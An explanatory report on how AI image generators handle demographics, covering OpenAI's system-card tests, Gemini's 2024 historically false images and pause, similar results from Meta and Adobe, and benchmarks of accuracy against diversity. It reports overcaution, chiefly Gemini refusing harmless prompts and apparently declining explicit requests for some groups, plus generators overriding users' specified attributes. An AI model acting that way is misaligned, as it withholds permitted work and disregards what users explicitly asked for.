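In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a new image generator for ChatGPT that was built into its language model GPT-4o, whereas DALL-E 3 had been a separate diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains a fuller policy on people whom the user doesn't describe. The model should fill in missing details to suit the context and show "a relevant range of possibilities", without always defaulting to the most common demographics. OpenAI wrote that there is no single "correct" balance. If a user does specify someone's attributes, the model should follow them even when the result is historically inaccurate.

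OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining skew by including more diverse examples in the later stages of training. This plan partly addresses Offert and Phan's objection to the 2022 technique. OpenAI did not mention a diversity instruction in its discussion of bias.

The company tested both generators with prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and repeated each prompt 20 times. OpenAI reports these results:

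| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The figures for DALL-E 3 are surprising because OpenAI had tuned the system to diversify the people it depicted. If it had drawn equally from the six reported labels, about a third of the people would have been white and a sixth Black. Either the rule was no longer active when OpenAI ran this test, which fits Conitzer's discovery, or it didn't work. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) similarly reports that only 21 of 1,612 DALL-E depictions of people in science and technology jobs showed people of colour who were not Asian.

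The 86% share of men seems to contradict the 2023 system card, in which OpenAI reported that the people in DALL-E 3's images skewed female. The difference probably comes from the prompts. Early users asked for whatever they liked, including pictures of women, while the 2025 test used prompts that didn't specify a sex, some of which named jobs.

GPT-4o's 79% is an average across prompts that must have differed widely, with some descriptions almost always producing men and others almost always producing women. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man each time, only about 1% of prompts would have produced 20 men in a row (0.79²⁰), and nearly all would have produced both sexes. In fact, 54% of the prompts produced the same sex all 20 times. Prompts for groups were much more balanced, with 56% men.

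OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL-E 3 on all its metrics, but the share of East Asians fell from 7% to 2%, and Southeast Asians stayed at 0%. OpenAI's main measure of balance is entropy, which is 0 when everyone in the images belongs to one group and 1 when every group is equally common. Entropy can rise when a model draws more Black people, even if it draws fewer East Asians.

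Entropy also fits poorly with OpenAI's aim of eventually having underspecified requests produce people who suit the user's location. A generator that did this well in Seoul would draw mostly Korean faces and score close to 0 for race. OpenAI said it did not expect either extreme, but it named higher entropy as a goal for its work on gender. It also tested prompts such as "The founding fathers", where variety counts as an error. GPT-4o met expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

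OpenAI's later cards, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 from April and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* from September, report tests for harmful content such as sexual or violent images but give no results on the demographics of unspecified people. OpenAI may still run such tests privately. In November 2026 it released GPT-Image-2.6, which OpenAI's *Changelog* describes mainly in terms of new features such as animated images.

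Language models, meanwhile, handle more of the steps between the request and the picture. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before drawing. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In tests with prompts designed to produce violations, 6.7% of its images broke the rules before the final filters were applied, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

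OpenAI shut down DALL-E 3 in its API on 12 May 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations*. Its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* set 30 August as the retirement date for the official DALL-E version of ChatGPT, which Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) describes as the last visible trace of DALL-E in the product. Researchers can therefore no longer use these services to check what the reported rule did. The January 2026 audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* included a newer OpenAI model, GPT Image 1.5, which the company also scheduled for shutdown on 1 December, less than a year after the audit.

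## Google Gemini in 2024: historically false images of people

On 1 February 2024, shortly after the diversity rule disappeared from DALL-E 3's reported system prompt, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini. Google announced it in *Bard’s latest updates* and in a regional post, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). In the main announcement, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described watermarks and filters against violent or sexual content. Google did not mention trying to vary the people in the pictures.

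### From launch to pause in three weeks

The first complaints were about images of ordinary people. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". Schoon reports in *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation* that the post that started the dispute showed requests for Australian, American, British and German women, all four of which had produced women with darker skin.

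Other users then asked for pictures of historical groups. By 21 February they were sharing images of US founders as people of colour, popes who were women or not white, and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Adi Robertson of The Verge reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a colleague asked for "a German soldier from 1943" and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

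Google apologized that day for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", but said that showing a wide range of people was generally good. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that images for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, would continue to reflect Google's global users, and that Google would adjust the system for historical subjects. On 22 February, Google paused the generation of all images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

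Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the fullest public explanation the next day. On 27 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai was also responding to complaints about Gemini's text answers, one of which had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing, but did not explain the technical cause.

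Google kept Gemini from generating images of people for six months. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 28 August that the feature would return with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google said in *New in Gemini* that paying users would get it first, starting in English.

### Too much range and too much caution

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes of the errors. One was that Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew without allowing for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He thought that someone who asks for football players may well want to see several ethnicities, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

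A simple rule could easily miss the historical cases. Software that only checks whether a prompt names a race or sex would treat "a German soldier from 1943" the same way as "a person walking a dog", although the country and year already largely determine the soldier's race and sex.

The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly classified as sensitive. A better mix of people in the images would not fix this, because a refused prompt produces no image.

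"Over time" is a puzzling phrase for a feature that was three weeks old. Chatbots don't normally become more cautious just because people use them, so Google had presumably changed something during development or after launch. Some of the refusals may have been a hurried emergency patch, because the block was uneven. On 21 February, Gemini would not draw Vikings for one Verge reporter. It also refused Robertson's request for German soldiers on a desktop computer, while the mobile app still drew one for her colleague.

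The two errors made each other worse. If Gemini varied people's race when a prompt didn't specify it and refused prompts that asked for a white person, users who wanted an image of a white person could not override the default by specifying race.

### What "tuning" meant

Google confirmed little about the mechanism. Raghavan wrote that the company had built the feature on its image model Imagen 2 and had tuned it. He did not say that Google rewrote users' prompts. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model or the language model, or only changes to a system prompt.

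Outsiders inferred from Gemini's images that Google was rewriting prompts. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) says that Google "appears to use a similar mechanism" to the one OpenAI used for DALL-E 3. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, wrote in TIME that there was "likely a submodule" meant to show darker skin tones, but neither she nor The Decoder claimed to have seen Gemini's code.

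One of Robertson's tests supports them. When she asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini offered images of "diverse" senators, although she had not used that word. Unless the chatbot was describing pictures it had already made, its language model seems to have had an instruction about diversity, so the tuning was probably not confined to Imagen 2.

The only detailed account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. According to Solana, the chatbot passed each picture request to a smaller language model that rewrote it. A request for an auto mechanic might become several prompts, including one for a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls and one for an African American woman holding a wrench. The system then checked the prompts against Google's safety policy, generated the images and checked those too.

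The smaller model had learned to do this from examples written by a third language model, which followed pages of instructions on diversity. If that is right, Google tuned a model to rewrite prompts, so Raghavan's word and the outsiders' guess are both correct. This would also make the rule harder to extract than DALL-E 3's, because the smaller model could follow it without having the instructions in its system prompt. It might also explain the missing exceptions, since a model trained mainly on examples about mechanics and teachers would be unlikely to have learned to treat a soldier from 1943 differently.

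A rewriting step is likely, because Solana's account is specific and fits the pictures, and OpenAI had already described a similar step in its own product. But Google did not confirm his account, and Solana is openly hostile to the company's diversity policies. His report is the only source for the arrangement of three models, and it doesn't give the wording of the rule or the mix of people Google was aiming for.

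The programmer John Carmack wanted companies to publish such rules. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that creators should "proudly stand behind their vision of what is best for society". He suspected many were ashamed of it.

### Three different faults

The pictures and complaints that spread in February involved three different faults, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

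The four requests for women are an example of filling a gap badly. A set of pictures with no white women is a poor portrayal of Britain or Germany, although Krawczyk pointed out that the results were not incorrect, since women with darker skin live in all four countries. Google did have a reason to step in. Balestrio describes research by Wolfe and Caliskan in which models that match images with text associated being American with being white.

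It is unclear how often Gemini did this. When Robertson asked for an American woman, at least two of the women in the results looked white, and people are more likely to share a set with no white women. The press reports from that month do not include a count over many runs of the same prompt.

Gemini's pictures of senators contradict what the request implied. Robertson asked for senators "from the 1800s" and got what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, so the date rules women out even though the prompt doesn't mention sex. Two Black men served in the 1870s, but an accurate set would still consist almost entirely of white men. The pictures therefore lack demographic accuracy, meaning agreement between the people shown and those who really took part. Robertson adds that such pictures erase a real history of discrimination,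 since they show women in a Senate that had no women.

The images of popes are a more mixed case. The Catholic Church reserves the office for men, so an image of a woman contradicts the request. A Black pope would be wrong in a picture of a particular historical pope, but a user who asks for "a pope" may have an imaginary one in mind.

The third fault is refusing explicit requests for some groups but not others. Morris reproduces a post by Frank J. Fleming, who had made a game of trying to get Gemini to produce a "Caucasian male" and had "not been successful so far". Semafor also reported that Gemini had sometimes declined to depict white people. Gilliard (2024) went further in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, writing in The Atlantic that Gemini seemed to resist generating white people altogether. That can't have been true of every prompt, because when Robertson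 asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, the results were nearly all white men.

The evidence that Gemini treated groups differently is weaker than the evidence that it refused harmless prompts, which Google admitted. Fleming's post does not show whether Gemini refused or drew someone else, or what it did with the same request for a Black man. To settle the question, someone would have had to send the same prompt many times, changing only the name of the group. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of "any particular group". This seems to respond to the complaint, but the statement does not show how uneven the refusals were.

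If the refusals were uneven, this was the most serious of the three faults, because Gemini did not follow the user's explicit choice.

### Similar pictures from Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator, Imagine, was also still producing similar pictures on 1 March 2024, a week after Google's pause, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). A request for people in American colonial times returned a group of Asian women. A request for professional American football players returned only women in football uniforms, so whatever correction Meta was using had not produced a varied group.

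Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tried similar requests on Adobe's generator later that month. The three products compare as follows:

| Request | Gemini | Meta's Imagine | Adobe Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| German soldiers in the Second World War | Black and Asian people among the soldiers | Blocked the word "Nazi" | Black soldiers |
| US founders | People of colour in some users' results | A diverse group in many images | Black men and women added |
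| Popes | Women or people of colour | Black popes | Not reported |
| Vikings | Women or people of colour | Not reported | Black Vikings |

The reporters tried only a few prompts and did not count results, so the table shows that the errors occurred but not which product made them most often. It still weakens the idea that only Google had the problem. Meta had trained its image model on billions of public Facebook and Instagram pictures, while Adobe used stock, openly licensed and public domain images. Since both products misrepresented the founders in the same way despite these different training images, the most likely common factor is an attempt to correct for bias.

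Adobe did not confirm that it rewrote prompts. It told Albergotti that it trained its models on diverse datasets to avoid stereotypes, that the images were "inadvertently off base", and that it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. It also said Firefly was not meant for photorealistic pictures of historical events.

The problem also affected prompts unrelated to historical events. Albergotti asked Firefly for a comic book character who was an old white man. One of the four pictures matched, but the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman, even though the prompt had specified age, race and sex. An Adobe customer had complained about almost the same thing in May 2023, when Firefly responded to a request for an elderly white man by showing people of different races. The problem was therefore publicly known about nine months before Google's launch.

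A larger study, *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025), found signs of overcorrection in medical images. It used four generators, including Adobe's Firefly and Meta's Imagine, to make 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. Each generator made 80 images for most diseases, and two people rated each image. Firefly and Imagine showed both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

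Yet 87% of the patients in Adobe's images were white, compared with 20% in the pooled data on real patients. Meta's figure was much closer, at 28%. A generator can evidently vary people's sex where it shouldn't and still show far too many white people. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that measures against bias caused the images of men with eclampsia, but they could not inspect how the products worked. They also note that general collections of web images contain few pictures of real patients, so the models may not have learned who gets which disease.

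### Ideology, poor execution or haste

Many conservatives thought the pictures reflected Google's politics. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, report former employees' view that the company put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, initially accused Google of timidity and compared the historical images to the rewritten records in George Orwell's *1984*. According to Albergotti, Thompson later blamed an extreme left-wing outlook in the company's culture. Solana writes that the Gemini team had heard about "overdiversification" before the launch and released the product anyway.

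US Senator Lummis's office published a letter asking whether Google would put "factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" when training future models. A later US executive order cites images of this kind.

The best evidence for the ideological reading is Gemini's behaviour beyond the historical pictures. Thompson pointed to its refusal to promote meat. An overly broad diversity rule doesn't explain a refusal to draw white people, but an overcautious filter might. Some requests that stress whiteness come from racists, and a model could learn to treat the word "white" as a warning sign.

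Much of Solana's article is about promotions, pronouns and banned office phrases, which do little to explain why a model drew Black Nazis. He also concludes that Google's greater problem was that "nobody's in charge", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company deliberately imposed a political programme through its product. The pictures from Meta and Adobe are evidence against Google's culture alone as the explanation, although people at all three companies may have shared similar views.

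Mitchell thinks Google had the right aim but carried it out poorly. In TIME, she credits the company with foreseeing that neutral prompts would produce too many white people, but faults it for taking a "one size fits all" approach and not planning for other foreseeable uses, such as historical pictures. She recommends that developers list how people will use or misuse a system before they release it. They can then build it to detect whether a user wants historical or varied images, and whether a request is ambiguous or malicious.

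Mitchell guesses that people skilled at this kind of planning had too little power at Google. She has a grievance against the company, so her view of its internal politics deserves some caution. But her description of the error matches Raghavan's, and some of the people who mocked the images shared Google's aim of showing diversity. One person who posted the mixed group of German soldiers wrote that it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases".

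Evidence also suggests that Google released the feature too soon. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarizes a Wired investigation in which a former employee said that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people in tests before the release. The testers asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block images of people altogether. Google allowed images of people at launch and blocked them three weeks later. Pichai promised better launch procedures and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), which suggests that he also found the earlier checks inadequate.

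Haste and poor execution explain most of what happened. Testers had seen the model portray criminals as dark-skinned, and Google seems to have overcorrected without checking enough ordinary requests. A few minutes of testing with obvious prompts, such as requests for the US founders, would have exposed the problem. Political views may still have influenced which errors the staff looked for, since a team worried about too many white faces might not think to check for too few.

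Gilliard asked whether there is a right way to make fake pictures of Nazis at all. An accurate-looking fake could do more harm than an absurd one, since few viewers would mistake a racially mixed Wehrmacht unit for an archive photograph. This is a good reason to label generated pictures clearly, but it doesn't excuse inaccurate ones, because a teacher illustrating a lesson on the early Senate still needs a picture that shows the senators accurately.

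### Google's image models after the pause

When Google brought back images of people in August 2024, it said it had made technical improvements and used better tests, more red-teaming and "clear product principles". Its announcement, *New in Gemini*, doesn't explain how Imagen 3 would choose people for an open-ended request or whether a language model would rewrite the prompt. Google also said users would "remain in control of the creative process" because they could ask Gemini to change a picture they didn't like. Asking for changes lets users correct a result, but it doesn't let them read or switch off any hidden rewrite that produced it.

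In 2024, people complained that Google's image generator rarely drew white people, but in Balestrio's January 2026 audit, one of its successors drew almost only white people for prompts such as "a person".

This doesn't prove that Google had removed its correction, because Balestrio used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) through Google's cloud service for developers, and the consumer app may treat prompts differently. But the result shows what a model can do with a neutral prompt when any correction is absent or weak. Balestrio links this default to work by Wolfe and Caliskan on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply "person" and to mention race or gender for everyone else.

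Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Image did comparatively well in the *EmergencyBias* study, but the study used scenes of fires and floods, so it doesn't show whether the model would still draw almost only white faces when asked for "a person".

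## How much historical accuracy diversity instructions cost

Reporters had tried only a few prompts on Gemini and its competitors. Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how much diversity instructions reduce historical accuracy, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, compares the people in generated pictures of historical events with the people who took part. The team could not test Gemini because of Google's pause, so they used DALL-E 3 and an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.0.

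### Deciding who took part

DoFaiR has 756 entries, each pairing an event with a group of participants. Of these, 600 test race and 156 test gender. The events run from 1700 to 2024 and cover six parts of the world.

The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then wrote search queries about who belonged to each group. Software retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or genders were dominant in the group and which were present. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They mainly compared the labels with the passages GPT-4o had cited and searched further only when the passages weren't enough. If Wikipedia doesn't mention a small minority among the participants, the label probably leaves it out too.

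### Scoring one picture

A program called FairFace labels each face in a picture with a gender and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Suppose a prompt asks for the signers of the US Declaration of Independence, who were all white, and the resulting picture has five faces. FairFace labels three of them White, one Black and one East Asian.

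Dominant-group accuracy is the share of the seven categories whose status, dominant or not, is the same in the picture and the record. White is dominant in both and the other six categories are dominant in neither, so the picture scores 7/7, or 100%.

Involved-group accuracy makes the same comparison for which groups are present. The picture correctly includes White people and leaves out four other groups, but it wrongly includes two, so it is correct for five of the seven groups, or 71%.

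Excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the historical record, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. Zero is the ideal, and a picture with too few groups gets a negative score. An average near zero can therefore include positive and negative errors that cancel out.

The accuracy measures overstate how accurate the pictures are. A picture showing three of the five signers as Black and two as White would have the wrong majority but still score 71% for dominant-group accuracy, because five of the seven categories would match.

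### What the instructions did to DALL-E 3

The researchers asked for the faces of representative people in each group, then repeated the request with a diversity instruction. In one version, they added "from diverse racial groups", adapted from Bianchi's team. In the other, taken from Hritik Bansal and colleagues, they asked for the picture as if anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races".

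On race, DALL-E 3's dominant-group accuracy fell from 77.4% to about 72% with either wording of the diversity instruction, and its involved-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%. Excess diversity rose from 19.0% to 28.4% with the "diverse groups" wording and 31.0% with the "irrespective" wording. This means the average picture showed 1.3 racial groups too many without an instruction and 2.0 to 2.2 too many with one.

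The five-point fall in dominant-group accuracy is probably more serious than it sounds. Some entries have more than one dominant group, and the average is 1.255. If every picture has exactly one dominant group, and it matches the record in a share p of the pictures, the score is

1 − (2.255 − 2p)/7.

A score of 77.4% then corresponds to a correct majority in about 34% of the pictures, and a score of 72% to about 15%. These estimates are rough because a mixed picture may have a tie for the largest group, but they suggest that the instruction cut the share of pictures with a correct majority by at least half.

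More diversity did not always mean less accuracy. The pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. In 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases, they also became less accurate about who was present. The added groups were sometimes correct, because the average race entry lists more than two groups as present.

Wan and colleagues report that diversity instructions increased divergence from the real level of diversity by an average of 181.66% and reduced accuracy by 11.03%, both as relative changes rather than percentage points. The 181.66% is the average of four increases for DALL-E 3: 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are large mainly because excess diversity started at only 5.2%. The average for race alone is 57%. The 11.03% matches the relative fall in involved-group accuracy in only one of the four comparisons. The average of all four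 is 11.35%.

The gender results also contain a likely mistake. With the "diverse groups" wording, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores on every measure, to two decimal places. Two different models would hardly ever match so exactly, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If the DALL-E 3 row is the wrong one, the 181.66% figure is wrong too. It would be safer to check the gender figures against the published version before citing them. The race results have no such duplicate.

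### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues also tested a fix. Before DALL-E 3 generates an image, a language model identifies who took part in the event and writes an instruction based on its answer. Software adds this to the prompt alongside the diversity instruction. They tested one version in which the language model relies only on what it learned in training and another in which it uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

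The team compared both versions with simply telling the language model to "think step by step". That sometimes failed in an odd way: the model worked out that only men had taken part, then planned how to change this to satisfy the diversity instruction. The involved-group accuracy for race was as follows, compared with 64.9% when the prompt had no diversity instruction:

| Added to the prompt | "Diverse groups" wording | "Irrespective" wording |
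|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Facts from the model's memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

With retrieval, DALL-E 3 did better than it had without any diversity instruction, and excess diversity fell to between 14% and 15%. Facts from memory were less reliable, and with the "irrespective" wording they helped less than step-by-step reasoning. For gender, retrieval only restored involved-group accuracy to roughly its starting level.

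The retrieval scores are probably too favourable, because the repair searches Wikipedia in the same way as the software that helped produce the labels. If an article omits a group, the label and the repaired prompt may both omit it, and the benchmark counts this as a success. Historians working from other sources could provide a fairer test.

The basic idea is still sound, since it addresses Gemini's failure to allow for historical requests. *KnowVis* (2026) offers some support from topics other than demographics. Rewriting 240 prompts to spell out the relevant facts raised the share of images that passed its checks from 27.1% to 40.8%, although most still failed. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) notes that a few proprietary models, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, can now look up facts through text search before generating an image.

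### Problems with the baseline and the labels

The 64.9% starting point probably already includes the effects of DALL-E 3's automatic rewriting. The team used the default settings of OpenAI's API, and the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* quotes OpenAI's documentation as stating that developers could not disable the rewriting. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same default for DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's cloud service.

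In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee suggested working around the rewriting by telling the system not to add any detail. DoFaiR's prompts don't include such a request, so GPT-4 may have added words about ancestry to the supposedly neutral prompts. If it did, the study underestimates how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. The API returned each rewritten prompt, so the team could have checked. Nobody can rerun the test now that OpenAI and Microsoft have retired DALL-E 3.

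The team ran Stable Diffusion 2.0 directly, with no hidden language model rewriting the prompts. Its involved-group accuracy for race started at 63.7%, close to DALL-E 3's, so OpenAI's rewriting was probably not the main reason for DALL-E 3's low starting point. The diversity instructions lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, compared with more than 8 for DALL-E 3. Models that are better at following prompts also follow bad instructions more closely, so the older model may have lost less accuracy because it ignored the instructions more often.

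FairFace probably caused some of the errors measured in both models. It has to assign every face to one category, although no clear visual line separates Latino people from White or Middle Eastern people. Because one mistake can add a whole group to a picture, mislabelling 5% of faces would give a picture of ten white men a 40% chance of appearing to include someone else. Such errors affect the scores both with and without the instruction, so the difference between the two scores is more reliable than either score alone.

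The scoring also favours pictures with few groups. Race entries have 2.255 groups present on average, so a picture showing just one of them would score about 82% for involved-group accuracy despite omitting the others. A picture with no faces would score 68%, more than DALL-E 3 got without an instruction and almost as much as it got with retrieval.

DoFaiR also applies its diversity instructions to every request, and every request is historical. It is therefore a good test of a rule with no exception for history, but it can't measure what the rule achieves for ordinary requests such as "a firefighter". A developer could eliminate the measured loss of accuracy by deleting the diversity instruction, but the scores wouldn't show how that affected ordinary requests.

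### Tests that include ordinary requests

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) uses precision and recall to measure both inaccurate additions and lack of diversity. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave race and gender open, such as "farmer", while the others fix one of them, such as "pope" or "Maasai person". Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, so it falls when a model adds people who don't fit. Recall is the share of the possible groups that appear, so it falls when a model keeps drawing the same kind of person.

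Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, meaning they seldom added the wrong people, but many had poor recall, meaning they often showed too narrow a range. Adobe Firefly was the exception, with the best recall but more inappropriate additions.

The team then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One added gender and race at random, whatever the prompt. Another had a language model identify which attributes the prompt left open, by majority vote over several answers, and then rewrite the prompt to match. This rewriting had the best precision and recall of all the methods tested. The result is better evidence for a fact-checking step than DoFaiR provides, because it covers the benefit as well as the loss of accuracy.

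The test is small, however, and some labels are debatable. The prompts labeled as having a fixed race include "olympic medal winner" and "roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria as well as Europe.

Diversity instructions can go wrong on ordinary requests too. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) added them to prompts for jobs such as chief executive, teacher and software engineer. Grok-2 often switched to drawing only women and showed few or no white people in several jobs. DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers. These pictures replaced one narrow range of people with another, though they weren't historically false. A correction can also work on ordinary requests but fail on historical ones. *FairImagen* (2025) found that some methods reduced the excess of men in ordinary jobs but also put women in historically male roles.

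### Is accuracy always the price of diversity?

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored eight image models for historically inaccurate diversity, from 0 (none) to 1. DALL-E 3 had the lowest score, 0.449, and Amazon's Nova Canvas had the highest, 0.636. They concluded that the models were sacrificing accuracy in pursuit of fairness. That explanation seems doubtful for Stable Diffusion XL, which scored 0.510, because researchers can run it without any diversity instruction. A model can also draw the wrong people because it lacks information about who was there.

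Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven video generators in *VMDT*, and the models' scores for historical errors ranged from 0.28 to 0.45. These models favoured men and white people more strongly than image models did but made fewer historical errors, which the team saw as a trade-off. The individual models fit that pattern only loosely. CogVideoX-5B had the weakest preference for white people in prompts about social stereotypes, yet it had the second-lowest score for historical errors.

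*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan et al., 2025) proves mathematically that accuracy and fairness conflict. A set of firefighter pictures can't both match the real workforce and show an even demographic split, but a developer can use different targets for different requests. The paper separates factual questions from those where a statistic shouldn't determine how an individual appears.

*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a user study, objects to the idea of a "factuality tax". In its example of the suffragette movement, an additional image brought out other parts of the history without hiding the movement's racism. The objection is fair for events where familiar pictures leave out people who were there, but it doesn't apply to an image of the 1850s Senate that includes women.

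### Current models

There seems to be no published rerun of DoFaiR on the image generators of 2026. In the closest recent work, which covers the present day, Mucher and colleagues compared three newer models with US census data, using prompts that mentioned surnames, jobs or places. Even for the two models that best matched the census, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen-4 Fast, about 31% of the people on average would have had to belong to a different racial group to match it fully. Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people whenever they made up more than 5% of the real population for a prompt.

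Researchers still lack good records of who was present in historical scenes. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares generated people with a language model's estimates of plausible demographics, and warns that the estimates are no substitute for historical records. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) checks whether a picture matches its period using details such as clothing, technology and architecture. A picture of women serving in the US Senate in 1850 could pass that check if those details were right, even though the Senate had no women members then.

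## When the rewriting step adds stereotypes of its own

Deleting the diversity instruction and rewriting prompts only to improve the pictures could avoid many historical errors, but the rewrites could still add stereotypes. They have to describe people and places, and the language model fills in those details from associations it learned in training. For example, DALL-E 3's rewriting step turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a description of a politician in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree nearby.

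The example comes from WorldView, a September 2026 benchmark that audits the rewriting step separately from the image model. Most earlier audits, including Balestrio's, could not separate the two.

### How WorldView scores a rewrite

The WorldView team wrote 280 short descriptions, such as "a family", "a lawyer" and "a party". They submitted each one in English without naming a country, then again with a country added, in a language used there. For example, they asked for a lawyer in Finland once in Finnish and once in Swedish. The benchmark covers 15 languages and 31 pairings of a language with a place, which the team calls contexts. Adding the version that names no country gives 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

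The team sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. All three models return the revised prompt to developers, which not every provider's models do. GPT-Image-1.5 also lets developers choose the language model that rewrites the prompt, and the team picked GPT-5.4 nano, which is small and cheap. Rewrites from GPT-5.4 nano may differ from those ChatGPT users get.

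The first score, markedness, measures how much naming a place changes the rewrite. Suppose the prompt is "a living room in Finland". Software converts its revised version, and the revised version of plain "a living room", into lists of numbers called embeddings, which lie in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. Markedness is the cosine distance between the two:

markedness = 1 − cos(angle between the embeddings).

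The score is close to 0 if both rewrites describe a sofa, a lamp and a rug, and it rises if the Finnish one adds birch logs and a snowy forest outside the window. The word "Finland" probably adds some distance by itself, so differences between countries are more informative than any one score.

The other score, flattening, measures whether the rewriting step keeps using the same few words for a place whatever the topic. Software removes the names of countries, cities and landmarks, then looks for words that are common in the revised prompts for Finland but rare in those for other places. It then calculates prevalence, the share of the vocabulary for Finland made up of these distinctive words, and spread, the share of prompts that contain words from the ten most distinctive. If "snow" and "birch" appear in the prompts for a living room, a law office and an advertising agency, the spread is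 high.

The flattening score combines the two shares, apparently by averaging them. A prevalence of 20% and a spread of 90% average to 0.55, which is Finland's score with Swedish prompts and GPT-Image-1.5. Oddly, a rewriting step that draws on a larger set of distinctive words gets a higher flattening score, although a larger set might mean less repetition. The spread is therefore easier to interpret.

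### Snow in Finland, pyramids in Egypt

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind. Longer rewrites do not explain these differences, since prompt length accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation. The three systems' rankings were broadly similar, with Kendall's tau between 0.57 and 0.67, which means that two systems put any given pair of contexts in the same order about four times in five.

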